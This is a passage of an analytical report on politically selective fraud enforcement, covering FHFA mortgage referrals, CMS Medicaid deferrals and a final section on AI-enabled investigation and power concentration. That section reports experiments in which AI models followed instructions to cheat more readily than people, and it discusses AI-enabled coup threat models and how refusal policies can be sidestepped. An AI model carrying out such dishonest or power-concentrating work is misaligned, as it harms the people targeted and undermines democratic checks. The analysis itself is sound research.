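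Pulte brought up the unit again the day after he published the letter about Cook. Bloomberg Law's *Pulte Says Cook Allegation Part of Wide Mortgage-Fraud Crackdown* (2025) quotes him as saying in a television interview that Fannie Mae had brought in Palantir and made great efforts "across the data set of loans". He suggested the Cook referral was part of this wider work. In the remarks quoted, he didn't say the software had flagged her.

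There is no public evidence that the software identified James, Schiff, Cook or Swalwell. Pulte referred James in April 2025, and his letter about Schiff is dated 27 May, the day before Fannie Mae announced the unit. The software could have identified Cook and Swalwell, given the timing, but nobody has published an alert, search record or risk score naming either of them.

The available evidence suggests that people chose whose records to search. Pulte once claimed to have received a "tip" but gave no details. The Real Deal (2025) reports that Fannie Mae employees complained that senior officials had improperly asked staff to open several officials' mortgage documents. Fannie Mae's ethics and investigation units looked into whether Pulte had obtained the records improperly. If these allegations are accurate, someone had the names before looking for the loans.

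The referrals could be partisan even if the software were neutral. Suppose it flagged 10,000 doubtful declarations, 20 of which belonged to nationally known politicians, ten from each party. Picking four of the 20 at random would yield four of the president's opponents only about 4% of the time. A person would still have to read the list and choose which four to refer. An official could also produce the same four referrals by typing four names into the system and describing whatever came back as the result of an AI-assisted search.

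Records of who searched for what, and when, could show whether an alert about Cook appeared before anyone at the agency had looked up her name. An earlier alert would support Pulte's account of a general crackdown. If someone looked up her name first, the software would only have sped up a search that a clerk could have done by hand.

### Pulte and Todd Blanche's mortgages

Pulte reportedly examined the mortgages of at least one person on his own side, Todd Blanche. *Bill Pulte Scrutinized Mortgages of Todd Blanche* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that he did so in 2025, while he was examining those of Trump's adversaries. Blanche was then the second-highest official at the Justice Department and later became attorney general. The two men were in conflict over the investigations into the adversaries' mortgages.

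According to the Journal's unnamed sources, some officials believed that Pulte was gathering information on Blanche and others to undermine them and make them move faster on the investigations. A defender of Pulte could instead argue that he was being even-handed, since he checked an ally's records as well. He is not known to have referred Blanche to anyone.

If those officials were right, the records were useful to Pulte even without a criminal charge, much like the files that President Kuchma's subordinates kept on Ukraine's elite. Blanche would also be an especially valuable target, because Pulte needed the Justice Department to turn his referrals into cases and Blanche helped decide whether it would. However, the account rests on what some officials believed about another official's motives, and no document has confirmed it.

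### The agency's defence

Pulte says he is rooting out mortgage fraud, which is a real problem. False information makes loans riskier than they look, and taxpayers could bear some of the cost because the government has stood behind Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac since the 2008 financial crisis. A respectable argument also exists for starting with well-known people, though it applies equally to prominent members of the president's party. A case against a senator or a central banker will warn far more borrowers than one against an unknown landlord, and the public has a stronger interest in the honesty of people who hold high office.

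The agency's enforcement has also gone well beyond politicians. Martinez (2026) reports in *Pulte, FHFA fraud crackdown heightens counterparty vetting risks* that by early September 2026 the agency had barred 51 people that year from working with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the most in any calendar year. This is good evidence that the crackdown is more than a cover for attacks on Democrats. It is weaker evidence about the four referrals, because barring someone from doing business with the two companies is a different decision from asking prosecutors to investigate a borrower. It would be better to compare the four referrals with all the agency's referrals over occupancy, including those of people with no political role.

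The claim of a general crackdown is also difficult to reconcile with the agency's treatment of its own investigators.

### The conflict with the inspector general

The agency's inspector general reviews the agency's work and investigates crimes connected with the companies it oversees. In 2025 the inspector general's office received the results of Fannie Mae's inquiry into how Pulte had obtained the mortgage records. The acting inspector general, Joe Allen, passed the material to federal prosecutors in eastern Virginia, partly because it might help James's defence. Pulte then removed him. James's lawyers, citing a Reuters report, say the removal was a response to Allen passing on the material.

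His successor, James Hodge, has been in a longer dispute with the agency. In a report completed in October 2026, the office said the agency had refused to provide records for at least three evaluations. One concerned the agency's oversight of a lender involved in apartment-building loans that had defaulted in June 2024. Taylor and Prentice reviewed the report and a decade of earlier ones and found that it was the first in at least ten years in which the office had told Congress of interference with its independence.

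According to the report, the two sides appeared to reach an understanding in mid-August 2026. Two weeks later, the agency told Hodge's office that it was "drastically reducing" its funding. Employees heard that up to 80% of the staff, about 80 people, could lose their jobs, and Hodge told lawmakers that his office would no longer be able to do its work. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee asked Pulte to testify (Williams (2026), in *In oversight preview, Dems demand FHFA's Pulte testify*).

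The agency denies obstructing anyone. Its spokesperson told Taylor and Prentice that staff had completed 56 document requests and attended 16 hour-long meetings for just three recent reviews. The agency also says the watchdog's budget and staff were too large compared with those of other regulators. Both claims could be true without fully answering the complaint. An agency can hand over many documents and still withhold the few that matter, and the case for a smaller watchdog is less convincing because the cut came during a dispute over access.

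The cut also weakens fraud enforcement. *FHFA OIG says budget cuts will eliminate criminal probes* (Martinez, 2026) reports that a senior official in the watchdog's office said the cut would essentially end the office's enforcement work. Dismissing most of the criminal investigators who look for mortgage fraud is odd if Pulte mainly wants to catch more of it. It would make more sense if he wanted to decide for himself which suspects to pursue. Saving money is another possible explanation, and none of the three evaluations is known to have concerned the referrals.

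### What Congress's auditors have found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, is outside Pulte's control. In November 2025, eight Democratic senators asked it to examine how Pulte's agency investigates mortgage fraud and whether he had changed its procedures. The GAO agreed within weeks, though Axios' *Trump ally Pulte under investigation by congressional watchdog* (2025) notes that accepting such a request is standard procedure. Its agreement therefore does not show that the auditors suspected anything. Axios also mentioned reports that a grand jury was looking into matters related to Pulte's mortgage investigations.

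The GAO planned to begin its investigation in April 2026, according to National Mortgage News' *GAO to investigate FHFA's Pulte over mortgage fraud claims*. By early December it had published no findings on the referrals.

The GAO did publish a short notice on 4 December about a different matter, the audit of the housing agency's accounts that it must by law do every year. It had completed the 2025 audit, which found one new significant weakness in the agency's financial controls but also found that the agency had dealt with seven of nine earlier recommendations. *Status Report* says the GAO could not do the 2026 audit because the agency did not give auditors access to the information, staff or systems they needed.

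The missing financial audit undercuts the agency's general claim that it cooperates with its watchdogs. It is not evidence about why Pulte referred James, Schiff, Cook and Swalwell, and the notice doesn't mention them. An inquiry into the referrals would need more sensitive material than an ordinary audit does, including the record of who opened each borrower's file.

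## The US anti-fraud task force and Medicaid payments to states

In 2026 the Trump administration began withholding Medicaid payments from states that it accused of tolerating fraud in the programme, which provides public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. It has held back nearly $4 billion from Minnesota and California, which both have Democratic governors. It did not have to prove fraud first, because the law lets it pause a payment and ask the state to show that the spending was proper.

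### Who holds the money during a dispute

States run Medicaid and pay the clinics, doctors and carers. The federal government pays its share, about 62% in California, but only for spending that meets federal rules. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, can withhold this money in two main ways. A disallowance permanently denies the federal share of past spending, usually after an audit. A deferral pauses the payment while the state produces documents.

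*CMS’ New Approach to Federal Medicaid Spending in Cases of Potential Fraud* (2026), a brief from the health policy research group KFF, sets out the timetable for a deferral. The state has 60 days to respond and can ask for 60 more. Once the documents are complete, CMS has 90 days to decide whether to pay or to begin a disallowance. The state bears the burden of proof in both deferrals and disallowances. The federal government keeps the money during a deferral, whereas the state usually has it while auditors work.

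Audits are very slow. According to KFF, the appeals board for these disputes ruled on six new cases between 2020 and 2025, on average 15 years after the oldest spending in question. CMS won all six. The largest disallowance was $195.7 million, for Michigan's payments to ineligible hospitals between 2001 and 2009. The next largest was just over $97 million, for Florida's hospital payments between 2006 and 2013.

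In February 2026 CMS deferred $259.5 million for Minnesota, and in May it deferred $1.34 billion for California. Each sum related to a single quarter, while Michigan's sum covered nine years. The sums are not fully comparable, because Michigan lost its money for good, while a state can recover a deferred payment. Minnesota said the February deferral was more than 15 times larger than any previous deferral it had received, according to the law firm Snell & Wilmer.

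CMS had a legitimate reason to want a faster process, because an audit that ends 15 years later is of little use against a sham clinic that can close within months.

### Fraud in Minnesota

In Minnesota's best-known fraud case, people connected with the charity Feeding Our Future stole money meant for needy children. The money came from a child nutrition programme, not Medicaid, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Establishes the Task Force to Eliminate Fraud* puts the total at nearly $250 million. A federal jury convicted the charity's founder, Aimee Bock, in March 2025, and dozens of other people have pleaded guilty.

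Most of the recent Medicaid cases are still at the charging stage. In May 2026 the Justice Department charged 15 people over health care fraud in Minnesota. The White House's *Trump Administration’s Full-Scale War on Fraud* describes one of the schemes as the largest autism fraud ever prosecuted. The White House has said that Medicaid fraud in the state "could total billions", which is a guess about what investigators might find rather than a total of what they have proved.

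Minnesota officials had begun to act before CMS did. According to a timeline from the Georgetown Center for Children and Families, a policy centre that strongly opposes the deferrals, the state told CMS in October 2025 that it had identified 14 kinds of service at high risk of fraud. It closed one of them, a housing programme, and paused payments for all 14 while an outside firm audited the bills. In February 2026 it began rechecking 5,800 providers, with unannounced visits.

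CMS challenged Minnesota's spending on the same 14 services. When the agency announced another deferral in July 2026, its administrator, Mehmet Oz, said most of the money had gone to providers the state itself had removed. "Minnesota removed the providers; we looked back to see how much they billed us", he said, as quoted in Disability Scoop's *Medicaid Withholds Over $1 Billion In Funds To States* (2026). Those providers' bills are a sensible place to look for false claims, but a state that had searched less carefully would have given CMS fewer reasons to withhold its money.

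### The task force

Trump created the Task Force to Eliminate Fraud by executive order on 16 March 2026. Vice President JD Vance chairs it, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is his deputy, and cabinet secretaries are members. Its job is to coordinate work against fraud in all federal benefits, including food, housing and medical care, and to develop minimum anti-fraud requirements for the states and other bodies that administer these benefits.

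When the White House announced the order, it singled out Minnesota and said there was strong reason to believe that California, Illinois, New York, Maine and Colorado had similar weaknesses. All six states had Democratic governors, including Minnesota's Tim Walz, who had run against Vance for the vice-presidency in 2024.

Vance had announced the Minnesota deferral with Oz at the White House in February, before the task force existed. He later promoted the task force's work at campaign stops for Republican candidates, according to *Vance and Oz announce numerous moves on Medicaid and Medicare fraud* (Swenson and Price, 2026). An elected official can fairly campaign on his record against fraud, but Vance gains more from a fraud scandal in a state his opponents run than in one his own party runs.

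### What the fraud centre's software does

CMS set up its Fraud Defense Operations Center, also called the Fraud War Room, in March 2025. The centre first worked on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. CMS's written testimony to Congress, *Protecting Patients and Safeguarding Taxpayer Dollars* (2026), describes software that analyses millions of claims a day for sudden jumps in billing, unlikely combinations of services and unusual geographic patterns. CMS also uses machine learning to refine its estimates of risk.

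People then decide what to do about the alerts. FedScoop reports that lawyers, investigators and other staff met for three hours twice a week to review the highest-risk cases and choose which payments to stop.

CMS and the task force opened a similar centre for Medicaid in April 2026. In about three months, federal and state officials took action against 50 providers over roughly $203 million, according to Physicians Practice (2026). One provider, a laboratory, collected $4.5 million in 2025 for repeat genetic tests on 520 patients, although a patient needs the test only once in a lifetime. Reviewers also found falsified documents. This is strong evidence that the method can find real fraud, and it would be just as strong whichever party governed the state.

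CMS has published much less about how often the software is wrong. Its testimony contains no error rate, no threshold for an alert and no count of alerts by state. Like Brazil's auditors, CMS has a reason to keep the thresholds secret, since they could help people cheat, but the error rate and the state counts would not. CMS also said it uses "prior enforcement history" to decide which regions and services are risky, so, as with MARA, past targets could look riskier just because they were targeted before.

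### How much of the deferrals came from AI

When CMS announced the February deferral, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spoke of "advanced AI tools" that would instantly identify fraud in Medicare. For Minnesota's Medicaid spending, however, the agency said it had combined traditional financial reviews with "new program integrity oversight strategies" to find services with unusually high or fast-growing costs. CMS's *Trump Administration Prioritizes Affordability by Announcing Major Crackdown on Health Care Fraud* (2026) doesn't describe these strategies.

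Officials gave more detail in July, when they deferred another $199 million for Minnesota and $867.5 million for California. Medical Economics' *CMS expands health care fraud-fighting efforts as it withholds $1B* (2026) reports Oz's figures for Minnesota, where reviewers questioned about $413 million in claims, counting both state and federal shares. Roughly $40 million of that, a tenth, involved providers flagged by fraud-detection analytics. The largest part involved the providers Minnesota had removed.

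The agency's letter to the state seems to give analytics a bigger role. It attributed $195.7 million of the $199 million to providers that CMS identified from past billing and "CMS data analytics", according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Weaponizing Fraud Against Medicaid in California and Minnesota*. Both accounts could be true if CMS fed the state's list of removed providers into its own analysis, but they did not show Minnesota how CMS had chosen the claims. A state official complained at the time that CMS boasted of its new fraud detection without providing the data behind it.

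In California, about $391 million of the July deferral was imposed because spending on one home care programme had risen by 24% over two years, twice the national average. Comparing growth rates doesn't need AI, and fast growth is weak evidence of fraud. California had told CMS in February that more people were using the programme, that they needed more hours of care, and that carers' pay had gone up.

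Based on the known facts, officials appear to have picked a state and then used several methods, some of them automated, to decide which of its claims to question. There is no public evidence that software chose which states to pursue.

### How $112,000 became $112 million

CMS finished its first Minnesota review in November 2026 and permanently denied the state more than $112 million. It examined 330 of the more than six million claims the state had paid in high-risk categories in the quarter under review. It rejected 78, worth about $112,000 in total, and scaled that amount up about a thousandfold. *Federal government denies $112M in Minnesota Medicaid reimbursements* (Ape, 2026, The Center Square) quotes John Connolly, temporary head of the state's human services department, who said he had "more questions than answers" about the method.

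The thousandfold increase is not wrong in itself. Nobody can check six million claims by hand, so auditors check a sample and estimate the rest. CMS rejected 24% of the claims it examined. If it drew those claims at random, the true share of faulty claims is probably within about five percentage points of 24%.

However, the total depends heavily on the sampling method. If CMS had drawn the 330 claims at random from all six million and scaled up the result, it would have arrived at about $2 billion, several times the sum it had paused. It must have done something else, such as sampling from a smaller group or picking more of the expensive claims. Either could be legitimate, but Minnesota cannot check the total without knowing which claims could have entered the sample and how much weight each one had.

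MPR News' *Trump administration denies Minnesota more than $112M in Medicaid reimbursements* (2026) reports that, by the state's preliminary reading, CMS rejected the 78 claims for missing or incomplete signatures, dates, addresses and other paperwork. The Hill's *CMS blocks $112M in Medicaid funding to Minnesota* (2026) adds that some dates did not match. States have to keep these records, and missing paperwork can hide the fact that a visit never took place. But a carer may also have just forgotten to sign a form, so the $112 million is not a measure of fraud.

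A CMS spokesperson told The Center Square that the agency was committed to protecting taxpayers and holding states accountable, but did not answer the question about the calculation.

### Which states lost money

Parduhn (2026) reports in *Trump administration pauses $1B in Medicaid payments to California, Minnesota* that, by 21 July 2026, all the deferrals in the crackdown had affected states led by Democrats. In October, CMS deferred another $1.2 billion for California. It had also written to Florida, Maine and New York early in the year to ask about their anti-fraud controls.

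| State | Governor's party | Main federal actions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | Democratic | Three deferrals totalling $550 million; $112 million of this later denied |
| California | Democratic | Three deferrals totalling about $3.4 billion |
| New York | Democratic | Letter about fraud controls; named by the White House |
| Maine | Democratic | Letter about fraud controls; named by the White House |
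| Illinois and Colorado | Democratic | Named by the White House |
| Florida | Republican | Letter about fraud controls |

Two states are too few to show a pattern. Democrats held 24 of the 50 governorships in 2026, so two states picked at random would both have Democratic governors more than a fifth of the time. The White House's list of six states, all with Democratic governors, is stronger evidence of a pattern. Minnesota's scandal would have put it on any such list, but the chance that five other states picked at random would all have Democratic governors is only about 2%.

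These states may have more fraud than others, and the White House did not claim to choose them at random. As with Indian politicians, nobody knows the base rate. Prosecutions show only that Medicaid fraud is widespread. In the national round of health care fraud cases announced in June 2026, besides those in California and Minnesota, federal prosecutors brought Medicaid cases in 18 states and Washington, DC, and state prosecutors brought them in 39 states, by the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' count. States with generous home care programmes may offer more opportunities for fraud, and Democrats govern many of them. That could explain part of the list, but not why the White House left out Texas and Florida, which have two of the largest Medicaid programmes in the country.

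The White House said that nearly 9% of Minnesota's food stamp spending was in error. This figure weakens its case, because the national rate for the 2024 fiscal year was higher, at 10.9%, according to the US Department of Agriculture. These rates include honest mistakes and underpayments, and food stamps are a separate programme from Medicaid, but the rates are calculated in the same way for every state.

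CMS will eventually have to apply a common standard to Medicaid too, but in 2026 officials could still decide state by state. From October 2029, states whose erroneous excess payments exceed 3% must repay a share of their federal money, according to CHBRP's *Timeline of H.R.1 and State Budget Impacts on Medi-Cal* (2026).

In April the agency admitted to the Associated Press that it had made a significant error in figures it used to help justify its inquiry into New York. The error may have been careless rather than partisan, but the agency accused the state before checking the numbers.

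### What the administration has done elsewhere

CMS says it takes a "risk-based approach" and concentrates on the services and regions with the most signs of trouble in the data. But many of its measures apply to every state. In April Oz asked all 50 governors to recheck their high-risk Medicaid providers, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2026). In May the administration began auditing the Medicaid fraud investigation units in all 50 states and stopped new hospices and home health agencies nationwide from enrolling in Medicare.

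The administration has also looked for fraud in Republican-led states, not only where Democrats govern. CMS gives closer scrutiny to hospices in Texas, Nevada, California and Arizona, and in 2026 it extended this to Georgia and Ohio. All but California and Arizona had Republican governors.

But these measures fall on hospices and other providers. When CMS reviews a hospice in Georgia, the owner loses income and the state's budget is unaffected. A deferral withholds federal money from the state after it has paid its Medicaid bills. A count of anti-fraud actions by state would not show the partisan difference, which is in who bears the penalty.

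Florida would be a good test, because it received the same kind of letter as the Democratic-led states. If it answered no better than California and still received its money, that would be strong evidence of favouritism. However, New York and Maine had not had payments deferred by late July either, so a letter did not automatically lead to a deferral, even for Democratic-led states.

In a poll cited by the Georgetown centre, 65% of voters thought politics was the main motive for the deferrals. The result measures public trust and doesn't show why CMS acted.

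### The April ruling

Minnesota sued on 2 March 2026 to recover most of the first deferral. It argued that the administration was punishing the state and using fraud as a pretext. Its evidence included remarks officials had made at the White House. Vance had talked about having to "turn the screws on them a little bit" to make the state take fraud seriously, and Oz had hoped the deferral would "get on the radar screen" in Minnesota. These remarks suggest that the officials meant to pressure the state, whereas the legal purpose of a deferral is to check claims.

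Lawyers in Comey's case argue about whether a superior's motive counts, but here the person who made the statements would also make the decision. The State of Minnesota (2026) pointed out in a court filing that Oz was "not a random politician" but the official with the final say. CMS (2026) accepted this in its reply but called it irrelevant because he had not yet decided anything. The agency also denied that its approval of Minnesota's new anti-fraud plan in March had settled the matter, and its lawyers wrote that fitting a new security system does not prove that nothing was stolen.

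Judge Eric Tostrud refused on 6 April to order the money restored. Becker's' *Judge denies Minnesota’s attempt to block $243M+ Medicaid deferral* lists his reasons:

- The agency's process had only just begun, and courts normally wait for a final decision.
- Some of the state's legal theories were novel.
- The deferral probably complied with federal regulations.
- The state's request depended on assumptions about what would happen later.

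Tostrud also noted that Minnesota itself recognised it had "a serious fraud problem". The Georgetown Center for Children and Families objects that the deferral notice did not give reasons or list the documents CMS needed, though the agency's own rules require both, and that CMS supplied more information only two days after the state sued. Tostrud thought the proper remedy for a vague notice was a clearer one. The center's *CMS Weaponizes Fraud Against Medicaid in Minnesota* reports his view that Minnesota had raised "reasonable legal concerns" about the government's motives, which the evidence did not yet support but might later.

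Stronger evidence of motive might still not be enough. Tostrud, quoting an opinion from a 2019 Supreme Court case, wrote that a court may not overturn an agency's policy decision "solely because it might have been influenced by political considerations" (quoted by Fox News). An agency that withholds money therefore has more freedom than Green and Roiphe would allow a prosecutor, although the loss can affect a million people who have done nothing wrong.

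### Where the dispute stands

The ruling made it hard for Minnesota to challenge deferrals promptly, because CMS can start a new one every quarter and a court may decline to judge each one until it is final. CMS deferred another $91 million on 29 April. The two sides then agreed to pause the lawsuit while they negotiated, but CMS announced the $199 million deferral in July, before the talks had ended. In September the court extended the pause until 4 January 2027.

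A deferral can be hard for a state to withstand even if the state eventually wins. CMS's lawyers said the first one was only about 7% of the federal money Minnesota was due that quarter, according to OPB's *The threats to Minnesota's Medicaid funds are unprecedented* (2026). But states generally have to balance their budgets, so a long pause can force them to cut services or payments to providers who have no connection with fraud. This gives the federal government leverage over a state for as long as the review lasts, much as a stalled case does over an Indian politician. There is no evidence so far that the federal government has used the deferrals to extract concessions on anything other than fraud controls.

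The November disallowance was about 43% of the $259.5 million that CMS had paused in February, so by the agency's own calculation, more than half of that money was not improper. Minnesota has until early January to appeal. If it loses before the appeals board, it can go back to federal court, where the government could no longer argue that the decision on that quarter was unfinished. CMS had not ruled on the other two deferrals by mid-November. On 3 December, KFF's *Pauses in Federal Medicaid Funding for Minnesota* (2026) put the total paused since February at $549.7 million, of which the state was contesting $519.2 million.

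California has more at stake. About $2.8 billion of its deferred money is for a programme that helps 930,000 older and disabled people live at home, according to the California Health Care Foundation's *In-Home Supportive Services (IHSS) and the Federal Funding Deferrals* (2026). The state disputes the deferrals, and if it doesn't recover the money, it will have to find another way to pay for that care.

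## What changes when one party controls automated investigation

All the enforcers described so far depended on people they did not fully control. Pulte could accuse his targets, but he needed prosecutors to charge them. China's discipline inspectors have to get data from offices that are reluctant to share it, and then they need staff to sort through the alerts.

Suppose a ruling party has escaped most of this dependence. It alone has AI auditing tools that can read every contract, tax return and bank transfer in the country. It has linked those records to surveillance data, such as where people travel and whom they call. Its AI agents can turn a suspicion into a finished case file. The courts are honest and convict only the guilty. The Chinese Communist Party probably comes closest to this, but people there still do most of the investigating.

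Köbis, Starke and Rahwan (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of using Artificial Intelligence to fight Corruption*, argued that the effect of AI anti-corruption tools depends on who runs them. Governments can use them from the top down to consolidate power, because power rests with whoever has the data and the code. Citizens and journalists can use them from the bottom up to keep officials in check. In the hypothetical case where one party controls automated investigation, only the top-down tools exist.

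### Audits turn hidden offences into known ones

An enforcer can't exploit an offence that nobody has noticed. Auditing every office-holder can greatly increase the number whose guilt the enforcer can prove, even though the number who are guilty stays the same.

The main obstacle has been the cost of skilled labour, which AI is reducing quickly. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI models on 45 tasks of the kind junior auditors do. In each task, the model had to search a fictional company's files, check the recorded amounts against the evidence and fill in a workpaper, a spreadsheet that documents the checks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, took about 11 minutes and cost $3.30 per workpaper. Auditors who worked on the project estimated that the same tasks would take a person two to 12 hours.

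If a thorough audit of one office-holder takes 50 workpapers, auditing 100 of them takes 5,000. At the rate Huang and colleagues measured, the AI would cost $16,500. A single human auditor would need 10,000 to 60,000 hours, or roughly 5 to 30 years of work. The real saving would be smaller, because the estimates exclude review by senior auditors and real files are messier than those in the test.

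Claude Opus 5.5's workpapers also contained mistakes. They passed about 96% of the individual checks, but only 69% of them passed every check. The model passed all eight attempts on 20 of the 45 tasks. If a case relied on five workpapers picked at random, all five would pass every check about one time in six.

Some of the errors would matter a great deal in a criminal case. Models sometimes relied on a document the company had prepared when a bank statement was available, which could let a careful fraudster escape detection. They also tended to fill in sections even when the necessary evidence was missing, so a weak file could look complete.

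Recognising fraud takes more judgment than the routine checks that Huang and colleagues tested. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) used real company filings and enforcement records, and found that mainstream models struggled to combine the figures, the managers' explanations and the evidence of how a fraud worked.

### Linked data lets a search start from a person

An audit starts with records and may lead to a person, but linked data also makes it easy to start with the person. An official can enter a rival's name, see the rival's tax returns, property, company shares, travel and relatives, and then ask the software to look for any offence. Robert Jackson warned about this practice, but the search now takes minutes and covers much more of the rival's life.

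AI agents can already follow a trail from a few clues. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 24 real cases of stolen or laundered cryptocurrency. The agent received a few known transfers and searched public transaction records for the rest. In one case, it started with nine transfers and submitted 712, all of which matched the researchers' labels. On average, 81% of the transfers it submitted were relevant, and it found about 60% of the relevant ones.

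The agent did much worse on the largest cases. In the three biggest, at least 85% of what it submitted was relevant, but it found less than 2% of the relevant transfers within its limit of 50 rounds of searching. This is worrying for selective accountability because most accusations would be right while nearly all of the network would escape. Whom the agent caught would also depend heavily on where it started, so someone who wanted to spare an ally could start the search elsewhere.

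The choice of AI model can also affect who gets caught. In the largest case, GPT-5.6 Sol came across slightly more of the relevant transfers than GPT-6 Astra, but it included less than 5% of them in its final answer, compared with about 52% for Astra.

Governments hold much of the data that such a search would need, usually in separate agencies. The best-documented recent attempt to give a central group access to this data is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump created in January 2025 to modernise federal technology and cut costs. He ordered agency heads to give DOGE full and prompt access to all unclassified records and computer systems. GAO's *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected* (2026) examined DOGE teams at six agencies. Four agencies reported that their teams had access to more than 23 systems in total, used for purposes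 such as managing staff, contracts and grants. GAO could not determine how much access the teams had.

GAO's earlier report, *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026), found that one DOGE employee had access to three of the systems that process most federal payments. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Worker Got Treasury Payment Data Without Security Checks* reports that the employee could view, copy and print the data, and was briefly given the power to change and delete records in one system by mistake. GAO found no evidence that the employee changed anything, but the employee sent payment information to another agency's DOGE team without encrypting it or getting approval. At the National Labor Relations Board, by contrast, a DOGE team asked for access to staff records, but GAO found no evidence that it used any of the systems that hold them.

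GAO's reports show that access spread quickly on the president's instruction, and that information from one agency reached a team at another without the usual approval. Data that agencies collected to pay benefits or salaries could reach an investigator in the same way. Members of Congress had asked GAO about data security, so the reports are not evidence that anyone used the records to choose targets.

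There is some evidence that governments put such data to new uses. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found that authorities had centralised administrative data and used it for law enforcement and political punishment. The features that made abuse easier appeared in both democracies and autocracies, but in different combinations. The study can't show how common this is, since it covers only six systems, chosen partly because enough public information about them existed.

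### Staff who might refuse or leak

Investigations also need staff, who can hinder an enforcer. A US attorney opposed charging James Comey, and complaints from Fannie Mae employees are one reason the public knows about the searches of officials' mortgage files.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make a similar argument about police forces, intelligence services and armies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Even a dictatorship needs people to staff these institutions, so it can't mistreat those people or their communities too badly. Some of them may also refuse an order. Replacing them with AI would weaken both restraints. This argument is about force, but it may apply to investigators sooner, because AI can already do much of their desk work, while armies still need soldiers.

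Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, extends the argument to government offices. It is mainly about future AI that surpasses the best human experts and could help a small group seize a country. One danger it describes is that a leader could replace government employees with AI systems loyal to that leader alone, removing the checks that employees provide when they refuse an order, report it or use discretion in carrying it out. The report also points out that governments have many legal powers they lack the staff to use. Cheap AI labour would let them use these powers more fully, including by enforcing laws selectively against political opponents.

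A related danger is exclusive access, where a few people control much stronger AI than anyone else has. Forethought argues that rising costs and government centralisation could leave only a few leading developers, and that their executives or senior officials might keep the strongest systems for themselves. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that a group trying to take power would gain a big strategic advantage if it could also deny its opponents similarly powerful AI.

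To concentrate power through selective enforcement, a party would need only software that can read ledgers and trace payments well enough to find real offences. It would not need robots or superhuman strategy. If the laws are broad and offences are common, it may not have to give an order that is illegal on its face.

Experiments suggest that AI is more likely than people to carry out a dishonest instruction. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* had participants tell a person or an AI model how to report die rolls or taxable income. When told to cheat as much as possible, people obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money, while the AI models obeyed about 60% to 95% of the time. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. They also cheated much less when the instruction ended with an explicit ban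 on cheating.

Another result from the same experiments may matter more. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves. When they could give the machine a general goal instead of exact rules, only about 15% were, apparently because they could get it to cheat without telling it to. An enforcer could likewise ask for the cases with the most political impact and let the software name the rivals, without anyone writing down an order to pursue them.

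Developers have tried to make their models refuse such work. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how much models help users who want to shift power, notes that Anthropic's policies prohibit helping anyone concentrate power illegitimately. But a request to audit one official who took bribes looks like ordinary police work. Forethought acknowledges that some misuse may become visible only over many sessions. Selective accountability is a good example, because the wrong lies in never asking the software to check certain other people.

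Replacing staff with AI could also help a very corrupt country become less corrupt. Köbis and colleagues point out that in such countries, police officers stop investigations in return for bribes, and prosecutors choose cases for political reasons. AI has no use for bribes and no career to protect, but the benefit depends on the people who control it being more honest than the staff it replaces.

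### The 100 posts with 60 cases

The earlier example had 100 posts, 50 held by the enforcer's loyalists and 50 by rivals, with 30 guilty people on each side. The enforcer had enough staff for 20 cases. Suppose automation raises this to 60, enough to cover all the guilty.

Even-handed enforcement now convicts 30 loyalists and 30 rivals. The number of loyalists stays at 50 if the two sides split the 60 vacancies equally (50 − 30 + 30), but rises to 80 if the enforcer fills them all with loyalists (50 − 30 + 60). An enforcer who pursues only the 30 guilty rivals ends with 65 loyalists if the sides split the vacancies equally (50 + 15), or 80 if he fills them all (50 + 30).

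| Loyalists at the end, with capacity for 60 cases | The two sides share the vacancies | The enforcer fills the vacancies |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 guilty people convicted | 50 | 80 |
| Only the 30 guilty rivals convicted | 65 | 80 |

With 20 cases, the enforcer could reach a two-thirds majority only by both choosing targets unfairly and controlling appointments. With 60 cases, he needs only to control appointments, because he can prosecute every guilty person in the country, including his own friends, and still end with 80 posts.

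Both even-handed and one-sided enforcement can leave him with 80 loyalists, but of different kinds. After even-handed enforcement, 60 of the 80 are new appointees who owe him their jobs. After one-sided enforcement, 30 are new, and another 30 are old allies whose offences he has on file. These allies know he can still convict them, so he may find them easier to control than honest supporters.

One-sided enforcement also leaves him with capacity for 30 more cases. He could use it to search for smaller offences among the 20 rivals who have committed no serious ones. If he found grounds to remove ten of them and replaced them with loyalists, he would have 90 loyalists.

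The enforcer may not need any trials. When he could bring only 20 cases, a guilty rival who didn't change sides had a one in three chance of avoiding charges. Now such a rival is certain to be charged. If all 30 guilty rivals change sides, the enforcer reaches 80 without convicting anyone.

These results depend on how common the offence is. If only five people on each side were guilty, 20 cases would already cover them all, and raising the number to 60 would change nothing. Automated investigation is therefore most dangerous where many officials have broken the law, or where the law is so broad that almost everyone has broken it.

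### A company as the enforcer

A company can also choose whom to investigate. For example, an AI company whose competitors use its software for accounting and email could search their records for offences. Contracts or privacy law would often forbid this, and none of these works documents a company doing it.

The company couldn't convict anyone, but it could tell the authorities what it had found. If it and four competitors had all underpaid the same tax, it could send the tax office accurate tips about the other four. The office would follow up every tip in the same way, penalise the four competitors and never look at the company that reported them. The company would have chosen the targets, but the tax office would have treated everyone fairly by its own rules and, like the government in Wayte's case, could defend the lopsided list by saying that it only acts on reports.

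The company might prefer to keep quiet in return for a contract or a merger. That would probably be blackmail, so it would be riskier for a company than stalling a case is for a government. Competitors could also move their records to another provider if they became suspicious, though this would be hard if only one or two companies offered AI good enough for the work.

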